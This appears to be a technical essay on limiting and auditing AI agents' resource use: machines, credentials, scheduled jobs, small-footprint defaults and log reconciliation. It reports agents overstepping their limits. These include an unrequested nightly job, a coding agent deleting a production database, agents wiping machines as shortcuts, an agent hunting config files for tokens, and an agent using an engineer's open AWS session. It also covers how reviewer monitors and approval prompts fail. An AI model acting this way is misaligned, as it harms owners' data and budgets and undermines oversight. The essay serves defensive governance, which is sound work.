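Sandman now runs its cleanup code however a request ends, even if a second cancellation arrives while it is handling the first. If a cancellation comes while Kubernetes is creating a pod, Sandman waits for the pod to exist, then deletes it or keeps it for reuse. If a deletion request gets no reply, Sandman retries until Kubernetes confirms that the pod is gone. Those retries can still be lost if the program making them exits, in which case owner references are the fallback.

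### The nightly job

The cost of the load-test agent's unrequested nightly job depends on whether it deletes its machines after each run. If each run rents three machines for two hours and then deletes them, the job costs $2.40 a night, or $72 over 30 nights. If each run rents three new machines and leaves them on, there will be 90 machines after 30 nights, and they will have cost $13,392, more than 15 times the cost of leaving on the machines from a single test.

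Killing the agent's process group won't stop this scheduled job. The system's scheduler starts each run, so the run isn't a child of the agent and doesn't belong to its group. Teardown would work if the harness recorded the job when the agent created it. A search for running processes would miss the job for most of the day, because between runs it exists only as an entry in the schedule.

The simplest solution is for the agent to offer a nightly test instead of creating one. Suppose the developer accepts because a big sale is three weeks away. The job is now part of the task and should keep running after the session ends, but it still needs an owner and an end date.

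The job could have a one-week lease that only the developer, or whoever takes over from her, can renew. Each Monday she gets a message with the latest results and a button to continue for another week. If she ignores it, the tests stop, and after the sale the job ends permanently. The job must not renew its own lease just because last night's test succeeded, since a successful test doesn't mean anyone still wants the results.

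Each run also needs its own limits. It should start in a new process group, rent machines with a three-hour expiry tag and use a token that expires at the same time. If the previous night's test is still running, the new run should stop and report this so that two tests don't hit the checkout at once. With these limits, a failed teardown leaves machines running for at most an extra hour or so, and nothing is left over when the next night's run starts.

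### Deleting what somebody else still needs

An agent can also clean up too much. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, March 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when he realised it was destroying the live version of a site, including its network, services and a database with years of course data. He later recovered the data with help from AWS.

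The work began as a website update and grew to include a cleanup of duplicates. Grigorev had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete. It then erased the production system "instead of just cleaning up duplicates", in Nolan's words.

Nolan gives no technical details of the mistake, but infrastructure templates are one obvious way it could happen. On a new laptop without its state file, Terraform can build a second copy of everything. If someone then supplies the old state file and tells Terraform to remove everything listed in it, Terraform will remove the originals. The commands work correctly, but the agent is mistaken about which resources the file describes.

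Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. That seems right, since a list of the resources about to be deleted, including the production database, would have given him a good chance to stop it.

Ordinary software makes this kind of mistake too. Yan and colleagues tested a simple cleanup rule that deleted the pod with the requested name after any error. When the error occurred because another owner already had a pod with that name, the rule deleted that owner's pod in all 40 trials. Sandman now gives each request a unique identifier and deletes a pod only if the identifier matches, which protected the other owner's pod every time.

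Agents also delete things as a shortcut. In InfraBench, some agents repairing a Cassandra database removed live copies of its data or wiped a whole machine so that it would rejoin the others. Such deletions were rare. The review flagged three destructive file operations among 16,511 recorded commands, though it may have missed some. Agents can also destroy data just by looking at it. In another task, they had to recover a damaged database from its log of recent changes, and opening the database first could erase that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations opened it first at least once.

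### What an agent may remove

The cost of leaving something in place is usually small and predictable, while the cost of deleting the wrong thing can be enormous. An agent that is unsure about an item should delete it without asking only if

*p × L < c,*

where *p* is the chance that somebody still needs it, *L* is the loss if they do, and *c* is the cost of keeping it until someone answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $9.60 a day, the owner takes a day to reply and losing the data on it would cost $50,000. The agent would have to be wrong less than once in about 5,000 times. It can't be that confident because a machine has "test" in its name or has been idle for a week, but a reliable record of who created the machine might be enough.

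This leads to a fairly strict rule. An agent may remove an item on its own only if all of these are true:

1. **The task created it.** The harness recorded the item's unique identifier at the time. A matching name isn't enough, and neither is a matching process number, because operating systems reuse those.
2. **Nobody else has started to use it.** A colleague may have begun running reports on the load test's copy of the database.
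3. **It holds nothing that exists only there.** If it does, the agent should first save that work somewhere the deletion can't reach.
4. **All of this is still true immediately before the deletion.** An hour-old list may be out of date.

If the developer explicitly asks the agent to remove something that an earlier task created, her request replaces the first condition. The agent should still show her which items it plans to remove, because "Delete the duplicates" doesn't specify which ones when the duplicates and the originals have the same names.

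Anything that fails the test should stay where it is and go on a list for its owner. Fazioli's tool applies the same principle to leftover processes. It treats a process as an orphan only if its folder has definitely disappeared, and leaves it alone if the folder is unknown, because "unknown is not gone". When the owner approves a removal, the agent should start with a step it can undo. For example, switching off a cloud machine ends most of the charges but keeps its disk, so the agent can wait a week for complaints before deleting the machine.

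The rule will leave some real orphans in place, especially after a crash that destroys the record of what the agent created. Sandman has a similar limitation, since it doesn't regularly search for pods without an owner and may miss leaks that nobody has anticipated. The remedy is to create fewer items without a record or an expiry date, not to let agents guess more freely. Agents will then also have fewer questions to ask. People who approve almost every permission prompt are unlikely to look closely at a request to delete 40 unfamiliar processes, but they might read one about a single database.

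## The case for a small-footprint default and how to write one

An agent that takes less leaves less to clean up. Users rarely mention machines, keys or schedules, so what an agent takes depends mostly on its default, the rule it follows when nobody has given it a more specific one. The argument for a small-footprint default has four premises:

1. **Cost and damage.** Resources that a task doesn't need cost money and widen the damage from any error.
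2. **Uncertainty.** An agent often can't tell what it will need later.
3. **Wrong goals.** Resources held without a purpose would help an agent whose goals were wrong.
4. **Visibility.** If agents normally hold little, people can more easily notice one that holds a lot.

Therefore, an agent should take little unless told otherwise. Few people would deny any of the premises outright, but people disagree about whether they outweigh the problems caused by having too little.

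### Too little can also be expensive

An agent with too few machines or permissions may fail at its task. In the PORTICO experiments, agents that couldn't request more access finished only 21% of their tasks.

A default that is too tight can lead to agents having more permissions than they need. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after each access error without checking whether the agent should have the access, because nobody revokes the extra grants later. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority just to get on with their work. Figures from Anthropic suggest that many already do. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly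 as broad because a Python program can run other commands.

"Little" therefore has to mean the smallest option that is reliable enough, with a quick way to get more. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes a useful check, the over-block rate, which is the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed and could have been authorized to use. A team could count failed load tests in the same way. If one test in ten fails because it needed a fourth machine, the default is too tight, since that machine would have cost $0.80 for two hours.

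Uncertainty about later needs might seem to be a reason for stocking up. Whether it is depends on how hard the item is to replace. An agent should keep an idle item only if

*p × D > k × T,*

where *p* is the chance that the task needs the item again within *T* hours, *D* is the cost of the delay in replacing it, and *k* is the hourly cost of holding it. Keeping one load-test machine for 12 hours overnight costs $4.80. If a replacement takes two minutes and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, the delay costs $2, so the agent should release the machine even if it will certainly need one in the morning. A scarce machine is different. If it costs $3 an hour and a replacement would take a working day, holding it overnight costs $36 and losing it could cost $480. Keeping it makes sense if the chance of needing it is above 7.5%.

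For a credential, *k* represents the risk of misuse, which doesn't appear on any bill and is hard to estimate. But an issuer can usually replace a token in seconds, so even a small risk is a reason not to keep it.

### Requests that interrupt the work

A stricter default could mean more questions. If a load test needs 12 approvals and the developer takes five minutes to answer each, the questions add an hour to a two-hour test. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this as the drawback of the product's original settings, which didn't let a user start a large task and walk away.

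This is a good objection to frequent approval requests, but an agent can keep a small footprint without them. The developer can approve a limit of three machines at the start, and the agent can then rent and release them without asking again. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses automatic review for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". When his work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action himself. A default can make the same distinction by having the agent ask only about items that affect other people or outlast the task.

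### The 93% approval rate

A more damaging objection is that people approve nearly everything, so a default that relies on their approval protects nobody. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The original source, Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives no sample size, dates or breakdown by type of command. Anthropic's later figure of 97% also lacks those details, so we can't tell from the two figures whether users are becoming less careful.

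An approval rate is weak evidence of how much attention a user pays. A perfectly careful user will approve 93% of prompts if seven in every 100 ask for something harmful, and 99% if only one does.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is much better evidence. The testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, where people who have seen too many requests start approving them without reading them. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, so boredom may explain some of the decline. An engineer might look harder at a command aimed at her own production database. Even so, human approval is a poor safeguard if it misses most dangerous commands at the start of a session and nearly all of them later.

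The objection is a good reason not to rely on approval prompts as the main protection, but it strengthens the case for a small-footprint default. If people approve almost anything an agent requests, the size of the agent's footprint depends on what it requests, and an agent that asks for an administrator key will probably get one.

### What a well-intentioned agent gains

An agent with good goals would presumably use spare machines well or leave them alone, so it is unclear why it should follow a norm designed for an agent with bad goals. A capable agent with bad goals might also follow the norm only while someone was watching.

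Well-intentioned agents still make mistakes, and they can do less damage if they have access to fewer credentials. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Another agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

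The point about a capable agent with bad goals is harder to answer. Training an agent to take few resources wouldn't reliably stop one that could fake the habit. Limits enforced outside the model would still apply to it, so this point supports enforced limits more than training.

The norm also helps only if someone can see what agents hold. If load tests normally leave nothing behind, a leftover administrator key stands out, but nobody will notice an extra key when every test leaves a dozen. But a default that ignores legitimate peaks in demand, such as a big sale, will produce false alarms that people learn to dismiss.

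The case for a small footprint is strongest for credentials and scheduled jobs, which can last for years without appearing on a bill and are usually easy to replace. It is weakest for small machines that switch themselves off, because an extra one costs less than the time spent discussing it. A sensible default therefore sets strict limits on what each resource can access and how long it lasts, and a looser limit on how many an agent can create.

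### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its principles for agents date to 12 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers resources in three sections. All three were then at "root" level, so neither users nor developers could override them.

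A section called "No other objectives" forbids the model to pursue "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as an aim of its own. The model may consider these resources only as a means of following its instructions. The rule covers the model's goals, not the amount it uses, so an agent that forgets to shut down three machines hasn't broken it.

The user and the model must agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. This scope should be as narrow and grant as little access as possible, without being so narrow that the user gets into the habit of confirming everything. OpenAI suggests recording it in a form that lists the allowed tools, any constraints on them, a deadline and a maximum cost. The model should ask for approval to go beyond the scope if it can't finish within it or if a broader one would give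 much better results.

The same section prohibits "resource acquisition" unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize it, and lists it with hacking and deception as a high-risk activity, but doesn't define the term. Under a literal reading, a request to load-test a checkout would not authorize renting even one machine, because the developer never mentioned machines. OpenAI presumably meant something more serious, but a team that uses this rule would have to define what counts.

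The model should minimize side effects, prefer actions it can easily reverse on its own, and record what it did and how to undo it. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, expanding permissions and delegating work to another agent.

These sections don't cover releasing resources after a task. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, but the machines the model has rented keep running after the timer stops it from acting. The load-test agent could stop on time and still leave a bill of $864 a month.

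OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025, in August 2026 and on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 text as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this text with an earlier version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He also reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, since users could already approve particular side effects as part of the scope. Under a new note, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. The 2025 wording about resources is worth checking against the new text.

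Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character could cover situations that no rule anticipates, but an auditor would find it easier to check a log against a rule than against a description of character.

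Anthropic has also published rules for the model that reviews Claude's actions in auto mode. By default, the reviewer blocks scanning credential stores for usable tokens, installing scheduled jobs or access keys that persist, and changing shared resources or jobs the agent didn't create. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, the reviewer could block the load-test agent's nightly job.

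### Where the default can live

A team can set a default in the model's training, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the harness or the cloud provider's policy settings.

| Place | What it can do | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Influence the model everywhere, including in situations nobody foresaw | That the model will follow the default every time |
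| System prompt | Fit the default to one team or task within minutes | That the model will obey, or that a later message won't change its behaviour |
| Harness | Refuse calls, add expiry dates and record what the agent takes | Control over actions that bypass it |
| Cloud policy | Refuse a request whichever model or harness sends it | That a permitted resource has a purpose, or that the agent isn't using another provider |

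Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that training is enough. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says Claude's outputs may not always match the ideals in its constitution.

A system prompt has the same weakness but is much easier to change. Lens' *Autonomy Levels* describes this kind of control in an operations product. The levels influence when the agent acts and when it asks, while the product enforces its policies separately. A user can raise the level by telling the agent to be more autonomous. This is convenient, but it means a casual remark can loosen the limit, so such a limit shouldn't be the only protection for a production database.

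The harness can go further by hiding a tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Suresh Babu give each tool a risk level and a list of authorizations. The agent sees a risky tool only if the tool lies on the best route to the goal and a trusted source has supplied every authorization on the list. Their system scores each possible route as

*score = number of steps + λ × total risk,*

with risk set at 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and picks the route with the lowest score. The owner chooses *λ* (lambda) according to how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk.

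Suppose the load-test agent could either use an administrator key in one high-risk step or set up a limited test token in four low-risk steps. If *λ* is 0, the key scores 1 and the token scores 4, so the key wins because its score is lower. At the default *λ* of 2, the key scores 9 and the token still scores 4, so the token wins. The two routes tie when *λ* is 0.75.

In a controlled benchmark, this method eliminated unauthorized exposure of high-risk tools, and agents could still finish tasks that required authorization. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when an attacker could forge an authorization by planting text in something the agent read. The method also assumes that the agent can't call a hidden tool, which may not be true of an agent with a shell. It controls which tools an agent can use, but not how many machines the agent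 rents with them or for how long.

A harness can instead review each action with a second model, as auto mode does. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A reviewer could make the same mistake when a user has approved three machines and the agent tries to provision six.

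Delegation creates another gap. OpenAI's 2025 wording requires every sub-agent to operate under the same scope as the agent that delegated to it. If that scope allows $15 and the harness gives a copy to each of three sub-agents, together they could spend $45. *Agent Contracts* (2026) closes this gap with a conservation rule that limits the subtasks' combined resources to those of the parent task.

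Cloud policy provides the firmest limits. On AWS, an owner can attach a permissions boundary to an agent's role, and the role can't exceed that boundary even if someone later gives it more permissions. Organisation-wide policies can block whole services. But the cloud company can't tell whether three permitted machines are running a test or have been forgotten. Telling the difference requires comparing each request with the task. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its task and what the run has already touched. In this model, that history can only reduce what the agent may do next.

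The cloud policy should therefore enforce the limits that must never fail, such as a ban on large machines. The harness should handle expiry dates and the inventory, because it can link each request to its task. The purpose of the work can go in the system prompt, and training has to cover anything that isn't written down.

### A default for the load test

The following default is for one load test in an account that contains no live systems. The amounts are invented.

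| Item | What the agent needs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three machines at $0.40 an hour or less | No approval | At the end of the test, or after three hours |
| A token that can place orders only in the test checkout | No approval | At the end of the test, or after three hours |
| Made-up order data | No approval | With the machines |
| A fourth, fifth or sixth machine | A stated reason with a measurement or documented figure | At the end of the test, or after three hours |
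| One extension of up to two hours | A stated reason, and evidence that the test is still progressing | At the new time |
| Downloaded public packages | A stated reason | After seven days |
| More than six machines, or more than $15 in total | A person | At a time that person sets |
| Any copy of customer data | A person | At the end of the test |
| A key the agent found, or any access to the live shop | A person | At the end of the approved step |
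| A scheduled job, or anything else that continues after the task | A person who agrees to own it | At a date the owner sets |
| Deleting something the task didn't create | A person | Not applicable |

If the agent uses everything it can get without asking a person, it will run six machines for five hours, which costs $12. The remaining $3 allows for storage and traffic.

An agent that states a reason can continue without waiting, but the harness has to check the reason. "The target is 1,500 orders a second and the documentation gives 300 per machine" justifies five machines, and a program can verify the arithmetic. "More machines will make the test more reliable" isn't enough. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the model that reviews its actions, because an agent can produce persuasive excuses. The harness should likewise check only the figures, and even a good reason shouldn't raise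 the limit of six.

If the developer doesn't answer a request, the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. When an action needs approval, lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that the agent stop and briefly report what blocked it, the current state of the system and a next step that is ready but not executed. The developer can then make one decision instead of reconstructing the whole problem. The agent should also stop trying after repeated refusals. Auto mode escalates to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

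The final report must list:

- every item the agent acquired, with its identifier, purpose and reach
- when each item ended, confirmed by the cloud company's records, not just the agent's memory
- everything that still exists, with its owner and expiry
- anything the agent tried and failed to delete
- every extension and every refused request
- the cost so far, including an estimate of charges that haven't reached the bill

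For example, suppose the agent rents five machines on the strength of the documentation, measures a higher rate and releases two after 15 minutes. Its report could contain this table, with an identifier for each item:

| Item | Purpose and reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machines 1–3 | Sent 1,500 orders a second. Test account only | Deleted at 16:05, absent from the provider's list at 16:07 |
| Machines 4–5 | Documentation gave 300 orders a second per machine, test showed 500. Test account only | Deleted at 14:20, absent from the provider's list at 14:22 |
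| Order token | Placed test orders. Test checkout only | Revoked at 16:05, rejected when tried at 16:07 |
| Public packages | Would speed up another test. No access to anything | Still present, owned by the developer, expire in seven days |
| Nightly test | Offered to the developer | Not created |

The machines cost $2.60 in total. The developer can see at a glance that only a folder of packages remains and that she has one offer to answer.

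### An emergency repair at night

Suppose the shop's live checkout fails at three in the morning and the engineer on call doesn't answer. An operations agent that followed the load-test default would have to wait, because any access to the live shop needs a person. If the shop loses $5,000 an hour, a 30-minute wait costs $2,500, while thirty extra machines would cost $12 an hour.

The load-test default is wrong for this job, but the agent still shouldn't ignore it when nobody replies. The UT Austin slides warn against treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission. They suggest a "break-glass" path, an emergency route to more powerful access, with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

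The owner has to set up this route before anything goes wrong. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. A monitoring system outside the agent's control confirms that the checkout is failing. The agent can't declare an emergency by itself.
2. The issuer gives the agent a one-hour credential that can restart the checkout, restore its previous version and bring the total number of machines up to 40.
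3. The harness keeps calling the on-call engineer and records every action.
4. The issuer can renew the credential once if the checkout is still failing.
5. When the checkout recovers, the emergency credential ends. The extra machines stay on a lease until the engineer or the normal scaling system takes over.
6. A person reviews the incident the next morning, including anything still running.

The emergency credential shouldn't permit the agent to delete data or create new keys. If the repair requires either, the agent prepares the step and waits for a person to approve it, even though the shop keeps losing money. An owner who finds that unacceptable would do better to put a second person on call than to let the agent take these steps without approval.

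During an urgent repair, speed matters more than keeping the number of machines small, so the limit on quantity is generous. The limits on reach and lifetime stay tight because someone fixing a system at three in the morning might use an administrator key and forget to revoke it.

### An operations agent with no final task

An agent that looks after a shop all year never reaches the end of its task, so under a rule like "delete at the end of the test" it would keep its resources forever. The owner can fix this by separating what the agent needs every day from what it needs for a particular job.

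The agent could permanently hold only read access to logs and permission to restart the checkout. Everything else would belong to a numbered incident or request with its own limit, expiry and final report. If the agent adds machines for a traffic surge, for instance, it removes them when traffic returns to normal. If it wants to keep something because it might be useful, it has to ask the owner to add it to the permanent list.

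Ending the permissions may not be enough, because what the agent read can stay in its working context. Parkinson and colleagues propose that no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to send information out or change something. Each one counts until the system discards the working context, even if the permission has already ended. An agent that read customer records on Monday and a stranger's support message on Tuesday therefore couldn't send an email on Wednesday in the same session. If an agent ran for a year in one session, this rule would eventually block much of its ordinary work. Starting a new session for each incident avoids the problem, provided old notes and caches don't carry the same data across.

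The agent also needs a regular substitute for the final report. It could send the owner a weekly list of everything it holds, marking the items that no current incident uses. Temporary items expire unless the owner renews them. Removing a permanent permission is riskier because the agent might need a rarely used one in the next emergency, so the owner should explicitly decide whether to remove it.

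AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter. That may suit staff roles that seldom change, but an agent that creates one unnecessary key a day could have about 90 by the next review. A weekly list of new keys would include seven of these, which the owner can check in a few minutes.

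## Auditing: tying each resource to an agent, a task and a person

An agent that has forgotten about a machine will also leave it out of its final report. Somebody therefore has to compare the report with records that the agent didn't write. For each item, an auditor needs to establish:

- who asked for the work
- which agent acted
- which credential it used
- which task the item was for
- what the agent created
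- whether the item still exists

The information that ties a resource to an agent, a task and a person is stored in different places. For a load-test machine, the cloud company has a record of the credential and the machine's identifier, but the task is recorded only in the harness, so the auditor has to join the two records.

### What each record leaves out

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
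|---|---|---|
| Cloud audit log | Each request to the provider, with its time and credential | The task, the reason and usually whether a person or an agent made the request |
| Process records | Programs that ran on a computer, and the user account they ran under | Programs that start and finish between checks, and anything they created elsewhere |
| Billing data | The cost of each resource and any project label attached to it | Keys and other free items, and charges from the past day or so |
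| Identity log | When an issuer granted a token, to whom and for how long | What the holder did with it |
| Tool-call trace | The user's request, the agent's commands and the replies | What happened inside a command, and anything after the session ended |

An agent's trace is usually the only record of why it created a resource. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log tool calls with their parameters and outcomes, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. Rejected plans can show whether the agent ruled out a smaller option.

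A trace can contain a single line for a Terraform command that created twenty resources. It may also sit on a computer where the agent can edit files. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) criticizes conventional logs more broadly because the party under examination writes, stores and displays them.

Records also sometimes expire before the resources they describe. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub's audit log keeps code reviews for 180 days and one class of Git events for seven days. If someone finds a nightly job still running seven months after its code was approved, the log entry showing who approved it will be gone.

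### Why the agent looks like the engineer

Suppose an engineer called Alice has signed in to AWS on her laptop, and her agent starts a machine from the shell. A shortened CloudTrail entry, with invented values, would look like this:

```
"eventVersion": "1.11",
"eventTime": "2026-12-01T14:02:10Z",
"eventName": "RunInstances",
"userAgent": "aws-cli/2",
"userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "Alice" }
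```

When an agent uses Alice's credential to call `RunInstances`, the AWS operation that starts machines, CloudTrail records the same entry as if Alice had typed the command herself, except for the time. The `userAgent` field identifies the program that sent the request, and she and the agent use the same one. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the fields that can describe a requester, including the type of identity, the key and the role session, but none is reserved for an agent or a task. The entry is good evidence that somebody used Alice's credential, but not that Alice chose the action.

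When an agent works through a Model Context Protocol server that AWS manages, the server's name appears in a field called `invokedBy`. But AWS warns that requests from an agent's shell go straight to the service under the developer's credentials, without this marker, so an auditor who filters for it will miss them. Even the marked requests can be missing from the logs of an account with default settings, because they count as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer switches them on.

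*Five Primitives* says that an agent with a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person in every downstream log. This is true of an agent with a shell, but slightly overstated in general because the marker is an exception.

The managed server also writes a separate entry for each tool call. AWS's example contains a copy of the request's parameters and a session identifier, which lets an auditor group the calls from one session. Matching these entries to the agent's trace takes some care. CloudTrail files don't list events in order, and a tool that the agent's software calls `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in the log as `retrieve_skill`, so a program that compares exact names would report a false mismatch.

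### Giving the agent a name of its own

The most direct remedy is to give agents a separate role, so that Alice's name no longer appears on requests she didn't make. But if fifty engineers share that role, the log shows which agent made a request and not who asked for it. AWS's `sourceIdentity` field can record that person. In an agent service that AWS describes, all users share one role, and the service sets the field to the requesting user's identifier for each session. The agent's later calls to other AWS services carry the same identifier. An administrator can require the field, and it stays with the session if the agent switches to another role.

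The harness can identify the task in the session name it chooses when requesting temporary credentials. AWS includes that name in the log entry for every action taken with those credentials. If the harness names the session `loadtest-4182`, the entry for the machine launch contains the agent's role, the task number and Alice's identifier.

Session tags can hold more detail, such as the project name, but they appear in the entry for issuing the credentials, so an auditor has to find the session name there and follow it to the later actions. Whoever requests the credentials also sets the tags, so the harness, not the agent, should make the request. A tag on the machine itself is also worth adding because it remains visible after the session ends and can appear on the bill.

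Outside AWS, a delegated token can record both the agent and the person it acts for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens, whose `act` field names the agent. The `sub` field can name the person. The service receiving the token has to log both fields for an auditor to use them. GitHub's audit log has similar fields, `actor_is_agent` and `agent_session_id`.

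Identity companies now sell this kind of attribution as a product. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes a system from HYPR that gives every agent its own token and a named human supervisor. When the supervisor leaves the company, the agent loses access at its next request. HYPR's chief executive says that in an early deployment an agent found an engineer's open AWS session and started running commands nobody had asked for, and the system blocked it. The story accompanied the product's launch, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem is.

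These labels work only if the agent uses the credential that carries them. If Alice's own login is still available on the laptop, the agent can use it instead, and the log will again list Alice as the actor. The harness should run the agent somewhere it can't reach her login. A correct label also doesn't mean the resource was needed, since an agent can put `loadtest-4182` on a machine the load test never used.

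### Reconciling the inventory with the logs

Reconciliation means comparing separate records of the same events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows two checks from financial auditing. The occurrence check tests whether the recorded events happened, and the completeness check tests whether every event was recorded. An auditor therefore has to check each entry in the agent's inventory against an independent log, and each entry in the log against the inventory.

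For an agent's footprint, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Write down the claim.** Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The agent cleaned up" is too vague. A usable version is "Everything the agent created for task 4182 on 1 December, in the test account or on Alice's laptop, is in its inventory and has either ended or has an owner and an expiry date."
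2. **Collect the records.** The auditor gets them from the systems that keep them, without going through the agent, and checks that each covers the whole period and every region of the cloud account.
3. **List what the agent created.** The auditor searches the logs for the task's session name, then for any other credential the agent could have used.
4. **Match the lists in both directions.** The match uses the provider's unique identifiers, not names.
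5. **Check what exists now.** The auditor queries the provider with a read-only credential that the agent doesn't hold. Tokens require a query to the issuer, and jobs require a look at the schedule as well as the running programs.
6. **Reach a verdict.** In Zhao's scheme, one proven exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

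Steps 3 to 5 can produce seven combinations:

| In the inventory | In the creation logs | Exists now | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent created it and later removed it, or it expired |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent kept it on purpose, or cleanup failed |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent lost track of it, or somebody else used the same credential |
| No | Yes | No | It was a short-lived item that the agent never listed |
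| Yes | No | Yes | The log has a gap, or the item is in another account |
| Yes | No | No | The request failed, or the log has a gap |
| No | No | Yes | It predates the task, belongs to somebody else or came from an unlogged action |

Deletions need the direct check in step 5 because logs can omit them too. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that CloudTrail will start delivering lifecycle events for S3, Amazon's storage service, on 21 December 2026. These events record when automatic rules move or delete stored files. If such a rule deleted the load test's order data before that date, an auditor using only CloudTrail would find a record of the data being stored but not of its deletion.

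### The load test, audited

Suppose the harness gave the load-test agent its own role and the session name `loadtest-4182`. The test ended at 16:05, and the agent reported that it had deleted its three machines and still held one token. An auditor checks at 18:00 and finds this:

| Item | Agent's inventory | Other records | At 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three machines | Deleted at 16:05 | CloudTrail shows three launches and three deletions | Gone |
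| Another machine | Not listed | CloudTrail shows a launch at 14:03 under the task's session name | Running |
| Order token | Active | The issuer granted it at 14:01 for three hours | Expired |
| Nightly test | Not listed | The agent's trace contains the command that scheduled it | In the laptop's schedule for 02:00 |

The undeclared machine contradicts the claim, but it doesn't show that the agent hid anything. The trace shows that one launch request timed out and the agent repeated it, so the agent received three identifiers for four machines. The extra machine has cost about $1.60 so far and would cost $288 over 30 days. If the agent had used Alice's login, the auditor couldn't be sure that Alice hadn't started it herself.

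**The expired token** makes the inventory out of date, but this error is on the safe side because nobody can use the token to make a new request. The auditor should still check what the agent did with the token before it expired and whether the effects have ended. This means looking for test orders placed after 16:05, connections that are still open and any further credentials that the agent obtained with the token.

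**The forgotten job** appears in neither the inventory nor CloudTrail, because scheduling a job on a laptop sends no request to AWS. The auditor finds it by reading the laptop's schedule, and the trace shows that Alice asked for only one test. Neither the schedule nor the trace shows that the job has run. If it runs that night under Alice's login, CloudTrail will record its machines under her name but without the task number, so a search for task 4182 won't find them.

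Alice now has to decide what to do with the machine and what to do about the job. The agent shouldn't delete the machine by itself, because the harness never recorded the identifier. One audit isn't enough to tell whether several such mismatches form a worrying pattern.

The harness could have prevented the first mismatch by recording each launch request before sending it. The timeout would then have left an open entry with no identifier, and the auditor would have known to look for a machine. Keeping these records needn't slow the agent much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking actions before they run adds less than ten milliseconds and produces a tamper-evident record as a by-product.

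### What reconciliation can miss

If five agents and two engineers share a key, an auditor can only narrow each logged action to seven possible actors. The auditor can compare the action's time with each agent's trace, but two agents may have been doing similar work at that moment. Separate credentials would show who took each future action, but they can't add the names missing from old entries.

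Resources in other accounts are harder to find. An agent that opens a hosting account with another company leaves nothing in the shop's CloudTrail log, so the auditor has to look for indirect signs, such as a payment record or a new key in `.env`. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that an outside service can see the account and network traffic an agent uses, but can't tell which session or operator is behind them. The paper calls for a protocol that would let the service ask the model's vendor to trace the action.

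Periodic checks miss anything that comes and goes between them. An hourly list of machines has a one-in-four chance of including a machine that lasts 15 minutes. A fixed schedule can miss a recurring job every time. If the auditor lists machines at nine every morning and a nightly test uses its machines only from two until four, the list will never include them. An event log covers these gaps. If the auditor doesn't have access to one, checking at random times helps.

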